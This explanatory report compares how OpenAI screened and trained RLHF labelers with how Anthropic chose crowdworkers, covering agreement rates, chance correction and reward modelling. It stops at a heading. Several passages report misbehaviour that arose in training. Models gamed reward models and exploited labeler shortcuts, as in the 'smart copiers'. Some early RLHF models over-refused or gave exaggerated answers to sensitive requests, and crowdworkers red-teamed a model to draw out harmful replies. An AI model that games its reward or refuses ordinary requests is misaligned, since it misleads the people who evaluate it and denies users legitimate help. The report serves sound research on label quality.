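# Labeler screening at OpenAI and crowdworker judgment at Anthropic in early RLHF datasets

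## Preference labels and how agreement between judges is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. It suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognize but hard to define with a formula, such as writing a faithful summary or a useful answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed learning a program's goal from comparisons between behaviors. Between 2019 and 2022, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic used RLHF to train language models, which are programs that produce text.

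OpenAI and Anthropic both paid people to compare model outputs and choose the better one, so each had to decide whose idea of "better" would count. OpenAI leaned toward setting the standard itself and looking for workers who would apply it as its own researchers would. Anthropic leaned toward finding workers who seemed thoughtful and letting them decide what "better" meant, though neither company followed its approach completely.

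Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than to human values in general.

### From a comparison to a training signal

The rest of this section uses an example from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). In a Reddit post, a 20-year-old man who is nervous about his upcoming first real date asks for tips. He met the woman at a festival a few days earlier, and they plan to cycle to the beach. Two models summarized the post. Summary A mentions the beach and the recent meeting and asks what to bring and do, but leaves out that this is his first date. Summary B mentions the first date, the cycling and his nerves,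 but leaves out that the two have already met.

A labeler, someone paid to judge outputs, reads the post and picks B, though another careful reader might well pick A. The labeler's choice is a preference comparison, which is one person's judgment that one output is better than another for the same prompt.

The datasets differed in how many outputs labelers compared at once. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for the best of four outputs, so that labelers did less reading of prompts for each output they compared. They had found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale. Stiennon and colleagues showed two summaries at a time. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless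 Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had Anthropic's workers choose between two replies at every turn of a conversation.

People cannot judge every output that training requires. Stiennon and colleagues ran a million training episodes for each of their main models and had about 65,000 comparisons. A reward model fills the gap. It is a language model whose final layer produces a single number, a score r for a given prompt and output, and Anthropic's papers call it a preference model. The difference between two scores stands for a probability:

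P(B beats A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training adjusts the model to make the labelers' actual choices probable. For each comparison it reduces the logistic loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a labeler picks B. If the labeler picks B, the loss is 0.37 and training moves the scores a little further apart. If the labeler picks A, the loss is 1.17 and training moves the scores toward each other by a larger step. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on the gap.

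Suppose that labelers split seven to three in favor of B over many pairs like this one. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the two scores is about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% probability that a labeler prefers B. The disagreement appears only as a narrow gap, which doesn't show whether the dissenters misread the post or wanted something different from a summary. Bai and colleagues checked whether score gaps matched how often workers actually chose each response. They found a very close match for models trained on helpfulness data alone, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

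In the last step the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The quantity to maximize includes a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point:

R = r(output) − β log [ π(output) / π₀(output) ]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the output, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. If training has made summary B twenty times as likely, the penalty is 0.15.

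The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what labelers have judged. Stiennon and colleagues tested heavier optimization against an earlier reward model. At first labelers liked the summaries better. Later they liked them less even as the predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. A flaw in the labels can therefore do more than add noise, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores well.

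### Agreement rates, gold labels and chance

The usual check on labels is to give the same comparisons to two judges, who may be two labelers, two researchers, or one of each. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which they choose the same output. When a company assesses its labelers, it often treats a researcher's judgment as the right answer, called a gold label. If the researcher prefers summary B, a labeler's choice of A counts as an error, even if A is the better summary.

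Small choices in how comparisons are counted affect the agreement rate. Stiennon and colleagues ignored how confident each judge was and excluded every comparison on which either judge was indifferent. These exclusions probably removed many of the hardest cases.

A larger problem is that guessing also produces agreement. With two options, a labeler who flips a coin matches the researcher half the time; with the four options of Ziegler and colleagues, a quarter of the time. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, warns that raw percentages can overstate reliability for this reason. The standard remedy is chance-corrected agreement, which puts guessing at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

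corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain the fraction. The bottom is the most agreement beyond chance that two judges could reach, and the top is how much they did reach. Take the two figures that readers most often set side by side, 77% between OpenAI's labelers and researchers on summaries and about 63% between Anthropic's workers and researchers. With two equally likely options they become:

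- 77%: (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54
- 63%: (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26

After correcting for chance, a gap of 14 percentage points becomes a factor of about two. A labeler would score 0.54 by reliably matching the researcher on 54% of comparisons and tossing a coin on the rest, which gives 54 + 23 = 77% raw agreement. A labeler who scored 0.26 would be tossing a coin on about three comparisons in four. Real labelers do not divide their work like this, but the example illustrates how much signal each rate contains. The correction also makes different formats roughly comparable. Agreement of 60% on a choice among four options corrects to 0.47, about the same as 73% agreement on a choice between two.

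The correction depends on how one estimates chance agreement. The version above, known as S, treats every option as equally likely. Cohen's kappa (κ) instead estimates chance from how often each judge used each label, which matters when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a collection in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two people guessing in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed rate of 90% is worse than chance. This problem mostly doesn't arise in preference comparisons, because their only labels are "the first output" and "the second output", and neither should be more common if the designer shuffles the order.

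Agreement also differs from accuracy. If one of the two summaries really is better, and two judges each pick it 85% of the time with unrelated mistakes, they are both right 72% of the time and both wrong 2% of the time, so they agree less than 75% of the time. If their mistakes are related, they agree more often without being any more accurate. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and can therefore tell the same story and both be wrong.

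### Random and systematic error

Random errors can favor either response. A tired labeler misreads the beach post, or clicks on A when he meant B. Suppose that 90% of careful readers would choose B, and that labelers hit the wrong button one time in five. B then wins 74% of the comparisons instead of 90%, and the score gap shrinks from about 2.2 to about 1.0. B still scores higher, and collecting more labels makes the model's ranking more certain.

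Systematic labeling errors go in the same direction, so collecting more labels reinforces them. Ziegler and colleagues found a likely example in their summarization work. Their instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Sentences copied from the source are nearly always accurate, and some labelers seem to have checked for copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The trained models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the text but skipped the preamble. Labelers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. The researchers offered the labelers' shortcut as one possible explanation but did not prove it, since copying is also an easy way for a model to be accurate.

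Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated how labeling mistakes affect machine learning. They generated 3,000 items whose true labels they knew, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. When the mistakes were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low agreement. The network scored higher when tested against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, which are the only labels a real project would have.

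When the simulated labeler overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and testing against the corrupted labels overstated the network's performance. When the underlying pattern was weak, this could happen even at a κ above 0.8, which many in the field took as a guarantee of good data. The simulation used five categories and a simple classifier, so its thresholds do not carry over to preference data, but the mechanism should. RLHF also adds a stage in which the language model is optimized toward whatever the reward model has learned.

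A single agreement rate cannot distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two judges disagree and testing whether their labels are still related. If they are, that is evidence of a systematic pattern, but finding no relation does not rule one out. The test also requires several judgments of the same item, and OpenAI usually collected only one per comparison.

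### Whose standard the labels express

A label can be an error only relative to some standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes a labeling project can have. In prescriptive labeling, the designer writes down one standard and workers apply it, setting their own views aside. Disagreement then means that a worker misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and either way someone should fix the problem. In descriptive labeling, the workers' own views are the data. Disagreement may be a mistake or a real difference of opinion, so an agreement rate is a poor measure of how good the workers are.

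Their experiment used 200 Twitter posts and three groups of 20 people. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

| Group | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
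| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking about criteria and supplying a short definition had no measurable effect on agreement. Agreement rose only in the group with detailed guidelines, which was also the only group told to give objective judgments. All the posts had divided earlier annotators, which lowers agreement in every group. The κ of 0.20 is not comparable with the 0.54 and 0.26 above, because it implies that people in the first group used one label for roughly four posts in five, so chance alone would produce about 67% agreement. If both labels had been equally common, the same 73.9% agreement would give a κ of 0.48.

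OpenAI's practice is more prescriptive, and Anthropic's is more descriptive. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. Bai and colleagues state that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean.

Neither OpenAI's labeling nor Anthropic's was purely prescriptive or purely descriptive. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues doubted that researchers' labels should be the gold standard for tasks on which people disagree about what a model should do. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful, and it trained a single preference model on everyone's choices. Pooling the choices this way fits poorly with descriptive labeling because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, merging labels hides the differences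 of opinion that it is meant to record.

This distinction affects how to read the two headline rates. An OpenAI labeler who kept disagreeing with the researchers was doing the job badly by the project's standards. At Anthropic, the same disagreement could come from carelessness or from the independent judgment the company had asked for, and there is no way to tell from the 63% figure how much came from each.

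### The papers compared

- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues, OpenAI. Continuing text in a given style, from 5,000 comparisons, and summarizing, from 60,000.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues, OpenAI. Summaries of Reddit posts, with a public release of 64,832 comparisons, here called the TL;DR comparisons.
- March 2022: Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI. InstructGPT, with rankings of outputs for about 33,000 training prompts, most of them from customers.
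- April 2022: Bai and colleagues, Anthropic. Conversations with an assistant, with about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons; the public release is known as HH-RLHF.

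## How OpenAI tested and trained its labelers

OpenAI began to supervise its labelers closely after a disappointing first attempt in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues had left quality control to Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and labelers rated the resulting summarizer far more highly than the researchers did. OpenAI trained and monitored labelers itself for the next project, and it added a screening test for InstructGPT.

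### The summarizer that copied

For each task, Ziegler and colleagues gave Scale AI short instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. The instructions for Reddit posts listed three signs of a good summary: it is useful, states the important points accurately, and makes sense on its own. The only sign of a bad summary they listed was information that doesn't appear in the text.

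Scale taught the task to a few workers it trusted and had them label many outputs. When several of them agreed on an item, Scale used it as a test question. It mixed these questions into its freelancers' work, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, and dropped those who did badly. This mainly compared freelancers with the trusted workers. Scale only sometimes compared their labels with the researchers' own, and used just a few of those, so a bad habit shared by the trusted workers and the freelancers could easily have gone unnoticed. The test questions also used outputs from the original language model, so as training changed the model's writing, it became possible to tell them from the real questions.

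Checking labels was harder because the researchers collected them online, meaning that workers judged outputs while the model was still training. The system retrained the reward model 19 times as new labels arrived, and Scale had to change its usual checks to keep up. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from some of that person's labels. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

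The finished summarizer copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The researchers evaluated it on 1,024 texts of each kind, using a majority vote of three labelers to decide which summary was better. The labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. However, they preferred simply using the first three sentences of the text to the model's summary on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

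Copying made the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset by hand, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements that the source supported. For a version of the model that copied much less, the counts were 11 and 20. But Ziegler and colleagues thought that accuracy could not explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. They suspected that labelers were taking a shortcut by checking for copying, which is quick. They blamed the online setup for their own failure to notice and penalize this shortcut.

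After the project, two of the researchers labeled 100 of the four-way choices that several Scale workers had already judged. The paper reports the results in two places that don't match. The main text gives 38% (sentiment) and 46% (Reddit summaries) as the researchers' agreement with Scale's labelers, and Kaufmann and colleagues repeat those numbers in their survey. The appendix gives the same two numbers as the agreement between pairs of labelers. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it lists every pairing with a margin of error. Its rates are below, with chance-corrected agreement in parentheses.

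| Who chose | Happiest continuation of a story | Best summary of a Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing | 25% (0) | 25% (0) |
| Two labelers | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) |
| Two researchers | 62% (0.49) | 61% (0.48) |

On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other far more than with the labelers. The labelers also agreed with each other somewhat more than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut that the researchers did not use. This is weak evidence of a shared shortcut, because the 38% has a margin of error of five percentage points and the difference goes the other way on the sentiment task. The sample also included only outputs from the original model, which copied far less than the trained one, so it is little guide to how the two groups would have judged the copied summaries.

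Another incident in the same project shows how little contact researchers had with labelers. The researchers had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. A coding error then reversed the model's objective, and the model learned to write the text that labelers rated worst. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run that is going wrong, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

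### Training and monitoring in the 2020 project

Six of the 2019 researchers also worked on the next summarization project, in which Stiennon and colleagues made two main changes. Instead of collecting labels during training, they sent labelers large batches of comparisons, which left time for checking between rounds. They also dealt with the labelers directly.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the task too, discussed the cases on which they disagreed, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. The new instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance:

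1. Essence: the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read.
3. Accuracy: it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: it serves the same purpose as the post.
5. Concision: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it sounds like the post.

Accuracy is now third on the list, so a summary that copied true but unimportant sentences should rank below one that conveyed the main point. The researchers also told labelers that there were no fixed rules for trading these qualities off against each other, and that they would learn how to weigh them through practice and feedback.

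Labelers still had to use their own judgment, as in one comparison that Stiennon and colleagues picked out as unusually hard. The post is by a woman who grew up without her mother and is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covers both the dresses and her trouble with the bridal party, but wrongly states that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

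OpenAI recruited labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Recruits completed a paid training course in which everyone labeled the same set of summaries. On some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the recruits who met minimums for both speed and agreement with the researchers, though the paper's description of the procedure doesn't include either figure. It paid labelers by the hour, so they did not earn more by taking shortcuts.

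During the main labeling work, labelers read the summaries before the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. The researchers called these notes "naive interpretations". They help because someone who already knows the story can fill in a summary's gaps without noticing them. In the beach post from the previous section, for example, the man's own summary described a first date after three years in a relationship. A reader who saw only that might think he had just become single, or that he was finally taking his girlfriend of three years on a date. It was actually his first real date with anyone. Labelers then read the post and marked a 9-point scale, from confidence that one summary was better to confidence that the other was.

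Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but about 10–20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could measure how often labelers agreed. They treated these agreement rates as a crude measure of quality. To help labelers improve, they also showed them the cases on which they had disagreed.

From time to time the researchers also labeled comparisons themselves and calculated how often each labeler agreed with them. They used the results to interpret each person's confidence ratings, because some people mark the far end of a scale freely while others save it for obvious cases. For each labeler, they looked for the confidence level above which that person's choices should match theirs 80% of the time on average. For a cautious labeler, that level might be only two steps from the middle of the scale. The researchers used only choices above these thresholds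 to pick the best reward model, but kept the less confident choices in the training data.

Labelers could ask questions and discuss difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and occasionally had video calls with individual labelers to talk through disagreements. They kept good labelers for the whole project and fired those who performed worst.

Labelers' standards can also shift gradually as they gain experience or new people join. To detect this, the researchers had labelers compare summaries from an early model with human-written ones in most batches. If labelers had preferred the model's summaries 40% of the time in one month and 55% a few months later, their standards would probably have changed. In practice the figure stayed about the same. This check can reveal a change in labelers' preferences, but not a bias they had from the beginning.

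OpenAI did not apply all of these measures from the start. Stiennon and colleagues write that their procedures became more rigorous as the project went on. They trained each new reward model on all the labels they had collected by then, so the final model learned partly from early TL;DR comparisons that had probably been checked less.

### What the procedure cost, and whether it stopped the copying

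Stiennon and colleagues report that the training data took thousands of hours of labelers' time and significant researcher time. They do not give an exact total, but 3,000 hours, for example, would be just under three minutes for each of the 64,832 comparisons. The researchers had to write the instructions, label examples, give feedback and answer questions, and OpenAI built its own website for the labeling. Because of the expense, the team could not have labelers write a comparable number of good summaries, so it could not test whether training a model directly on such summaries would have worked as well.

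Labelers appear to have favored copying less in 2020 than in 2019, though the comparison is rough. In 2019, Scale's labelers had preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying methods like this one did poorly on Reddit posts with their own labelers. The new training and instructions probably explain part of the difference, but the human-written summaries had also changed. The team had kept only those within a narrow range of lengths, excluding very short ones, which were usually poor.

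On news articles, the new labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries. This time the researchers read a sample of 143 comparisons to find out why. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the copied sentences much higher, and their explanations made sense. Of the human-written summaries in those 20 cases, 13 left out a key point and 10 included information that was not in the article. This is probably because the summaries were highlights from news websites, often written for people who had already seen the headline.

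This suggests that the 2019 labelers may have been partly right to prefer copied news sentences to the human-written highlights, because some of those highlights were worse. The Reddit result is stronger evidence of a labeling problem, because there the preference for copying largely disappeared once OpenAI changed its methods.

For its next summarization project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), OpenAI used a similar training process and many of the same labelers. A second labeler often gave detailed feedback on the first one's work, and the first could reply. Because labelers in the 2020 project had tended to favor longer summaries, labelers now had to imagine that each summary had a word budget equal to its own length and choose the one that used its budget better. Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

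### The InstructGPT screening test

InstructGPT required labelers to judge much more than summaries. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who asked for stories, advice, translations and many other things, and some of the prompts dealt with sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues wanted labelers who were aware of the preferences of different demographic groups and good at recognizing harmful text. They recruited candidates through Upwork and Scale AI and assessed them in four ways:

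- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked prompts and outputs that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers had marked the same material and measured how often the candidates agreed with them.
- **Ranking outputs.** Candidates ranked several outputs for the same customer prompt by overall quality. The researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
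- **Writing responses.** Candidates answered a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and calculated an average for each candidate.
- **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The flagging and ranking tests both measured agreement with gold labels. The writing test also depended on the researchers' opinions, but it gave candidates more freedom, because someone could write an excellent answer that no researcher would have thought of. It was relevant to the job, since labelers also wrote example responses that OpenAI used to train its models.

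OpenAI wanted a team that could recognize offensive material across many cultures, but it could not legally hire contractors based on demographic criteria, so it asked candidates what they knew about different cultural groups. Ouyang and colleagues do not mention any check on the answers. Unlike the other screening questions, this one concerned the team as a whole, because the usefulness of a candidate's knowledge depended on what the other candidates knew.

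The researchers set "soft" cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. They worked with anonymized results and looked for people who did well on every part. They made the final choice subjectively because the question about groups had no objective score. They ended up with about 40 people.

Agreement of 75% was therefore not a requirement for the job. A strict cutoff would also have been hard to justify, because OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time on summaries in 2020. Judging summaries is a different task, but if the researchers agreed about as often on InstructGPT outputs, some of them might have scored below 75%.

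The same percentage agreement can also mean different things in different parts of the test. When candidates choose between two outputs, 75% agreement corresponds to a chance-corrected score of 0.50. For flagging, the chance-corrected score depends on how much of the material is sensitive, which Ouyang and colleagues do not report. If only one item in five were sensitive, a candidate who never flagged anything would agree with the researchers 80% of the time. The written responses would have helped expose such a candidate, which is a good reason not to rely on agreement alone.

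Some later descriptions of the test are inaccurate. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), annotators were "soft" rejected if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Although this keeps the word "soft", it suggests a rule for rejecting people, and Ouyang and colleagues describe no such rule. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that OpenAI chose annotators for GPT-3 who agreed with each other at a high rate, 76%. The InstructGPT test compared candidates with researchers, not with each other, and it had no 76% cutoff.

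Meta, by contrast, set firm pass marks when it selected annotators for Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers in one test and score 4 out of 5 on its written examples. In another test, they had to agree with the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions (at least 87%).

It is unclear whether OpenAI kept using its own test. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers choose the values and data behind their models, found no further information about how OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-4 and later work.

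### An invented candidate

An example shows how the four parts could fit together. The candidate, her scores and the number of questions are all invented.

Ana labels 200 passages and agrees with the researchers on 156 of them, or 78%, which is slightly above the cutoff. She makes most of her mistakes on political jokes that she does not consider sensitive.

Ana then ranks four outputs for each of ten prompts, which gives 60 pairs. On one prompt, a researcher ranks the outputs A, B, C, D and she ranks them B, A, C, D. She disagrees with the researcher about A and B but agrees on the other five pairs. Over all ten prompts she agrees on 43 of the 60 pairs, or 72%, which is two pairs short of the cutoff.

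For the writing test, she answers five sensitive prompts, including one from a teenager who wants to tell his religious parents that he no longer believes. Her scores are 7, 6, 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.4. Finally, she writes that she can recognize insults against Roma people and coded language in Balkan politics, two skills no other candidate has mentioned.

A strict 75% rule would exclude Ana because of her rankings. With a soft cutoff, the researchers could decide that her writing and unusual knowledge made up for a small shortfall. The shortfall could also be bad luck. A labeler whose true agreement rate was exactly 75% would match the researchers on 43 or fewer of 60 independent pairs about a third of the time. Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent, so luck probably matters even more.

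The researchers might decide differently if three stronger candidates also knew the Balkans well, because Ana would then add less to the team even with the same scores. A disadvantage of this flexibility is that nobody outside OpenAI can work out from the published cutoffs who would have been hired.

### What InstructGPT labelers had to do

As in 2020, OpenAI trained the people it selected, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because close communication is easier with a few people who do the work full-time. They acknowledge that their own preferences influenced the models through the instructions and chat room answers.

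For each prompt, labelers first tried to work out what the user wanted, and skipped the prompt if this was very unclear. They scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. Early in the project, labelers also had to decide whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers replaced this question with ones about more specific problems because it required too much guessing about how someone might use the text.

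OpenAI changed its instructions to labelers during the project, including which criteria to prioritize. It told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. Suppose a user asks for an insulting poem about a neighbor, and one output is the poem while the other is a polite refusal. A labeler following the training instructions would generally have reason to prefer the poem, but the same labeler might well prefer the refusal in the final evaluation.

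Ouyang and colleagues say they put helpfulness first because the alternative required difficult design decisions, which they left for later work. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones, and different uses of a model carry different risks. The detailed instructions they published are for the final evaluations, so they are a poor guide to how labelers weighed helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness in the training data. Under those instructions, a labeler should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless output. The exception is when another output is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

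It seems slightly odd that OpenAI chose labelers partly for their ability to recognize harmful text, then told them to prioritize helpfulness over harmlessness when labeling training data. That ability was still useful for the yes-or-no questions and the final evaluations. But most of the work did not depend on it directly, since labelers marked only 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model as containing sensitive content.

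In an anonymous, voluntary survey of OpenAI's labelers, all 19 who responded agreed that they had understood what they were supposed to do, and 17 agreed that the pay was fair. The roughly 20 who did not respond may have been less satisfied.

OpenAI told its labelers to reward outputs that admitted uncertainty, and the finished model sometimes hedged even when the answer was obvious. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction was partly responsible. A screening test based on agreement with the researchers would not catch this kind of systematic error, because the labelers were doing what the researchers had asked.

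## How Anthropic collected labels from crowdworkers

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model about subjects they chose and picked between two replies as they went, whereas OpenAI's labelers mostly judged outputs for posts and prompts that other people had written. Anthropic's approach produced more varied data but made the workers' choices much harder to check. Anthropic picked its regular workers by how well they wrote, and did not select or drop anyone for how often they agreed with its researchers.

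### Choosing between two replies

Anthropic had tried a similar interface for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Askell, Bai and colleagues showed workers two replies at a time and asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one. The instructions, which the GitHub user jareddk posted online, have the heading "Train an AI assistant to be helpful and honest" and invite workers to get help with any text-based task. About 6,000 comparisons showed only a small gap between a model with 13 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) and one with 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the workers' training and incentives, so Anthropic knew early on that label quality could be a problem.

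Bai and colleagues kept the basic design. They thought human feedback was most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules, so they wanted a task that felt familiar. They chose conversation, which can also include almost any text-based task.

Suppose a worker asks how to introduce her new dog to her cat. She sees two replies, which may come from the same model or two different ones, and clicks a button to indicate which she prefers and how strongly. The conversation continues from the reply she chose. If she then asks what to do if the cat hides, she sees two more replies. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

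Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest available preference. They weighted the rest equally, whether the preference was moderate or strong. Discarding the weakest preferences probably removed many labels that were close to guesses, but it also left the data with no ties and few pairs of equally good replies.

Workers collecting harmlessness data red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to make it misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. A worker might ask for help planning a bank robbery, or try to provoke the model into abusive language, and then choose the more harmful reply. Anthropic trained its preference model to score that reply lower.

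The data came in three batches, as Anthropic put better models into the interface:

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several replies, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None |

The starting model had 52 billion parameters and had learned to imitate a model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. For the second batch, a preference model trained on the first batch chose the best replies to show workers. For the third, Anthropic trained new models about once a week for around five weeks. More than half of the helpfulness data came from the second and third batches, but about 95% of the harmlessness data came from the starting model.

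Because each conversation continued from the chosen reply, helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on and red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. This let workers explore how badly a model could behave, but it gave the model few examples of how to handle a harmful conversation well. Some early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought their collection method was partly responsible. A model could score well on harmlessness just by refusing, and the data contained little of what they called "hostage negotiation", in which a model explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it.

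Anthropic could instead have asked workers to attack the model but choose the less harmful reply. In early versions of the experiment, some workers found it confusing to pursue one goal in their messages and the opposite goal in their choices, and they often made mistakes. Anthropic would have needed clearer instructions for this, but it wanted to let workers decide what "harmful" meant.

### Selecting workers by their writing

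Anthropic recruited most of its workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It invited only US workers with a "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record on the site. Bai and colleagues had also tried the general and international MTurk populations. Data from those workers seemed considerably worse, though they judged this from spot-checks, not a systematic study.

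Anthropic evaluated only the most prolific workers who passed this first filter, roughly 20 people who together produced about 80% of the data. Its researchers read some of these workers' conversations, looking mainly for sophistication and variety, and did not score their choices between replies. Those who did well became "select" workers, whom Anthropic kept employing throughout the project. It banned a small number of others for very poor work.

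Anthropic also hired people through Upwork, the freelancing site that OpenAI had used, with similarly light vetting. The select group eventually had about 30 members, split roughly evenly between Upwork and MTurk, who regularly received high-priority tasks. A second group of MTurk workers, who also had the Masters qualification, worked less regularly and mostly did red-teaming.

MTurk workers made 80–85% of the select group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because they took on more work. Anthropic paid them per task, which encouraged them to finish conversations quickly. It paid its Upwork workers by the hour and found it easier to get very high-quality conversations that way. OpenAI had also chosen hourly pay for its 2020 summarization project. Anthropic tried to keep everyone's pay well above California's minimum wage, and it raised its MTurk rates when slower models made the tasks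 take longer.

Anthropic checked crowdworkers' writing because Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting discussions with the model would also judge its replies better. Writing was also easier to check, because a researcher can quickly tell whether someone asks varied and thoughtful questions. Checking whether that person chose the right reply requires reading both replies and perhaps looking things up.

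The conjecture is plausible, since someone who writes carefully probably reads carefully too. But a worker might ask an excellent question about inheritance tax and have no idea which of two confident answers is correct. Choosing people for sophisticated conversations could make this more common, because it favors those who ask about difficult subjects.

Anthropic also hoped that, for the same money, varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset that it had checked and filtered more intensively. That phrase usually means averaging many people's answers to the same question so that their individual mistakes cancel out. But Anthropic's workers normally judged only the replies in their own conversations, so they were answering different questions. Any averaging had to happen inside the preference model as it learned from many similar comparisons.

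The crowd was also fairly small. If about 20 people had supplied 80% of the 162,000 comparisons, each would have made nearly 6,500 on average, and one person's habits could have noticeably influenced the model. OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT, so Anthropic's core group was no larger than OpenAI's screened team. The greater variety in Anthropic's data came more from letting workers talk about whatever they liked than from the number of workers.

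### The argument against gold labels

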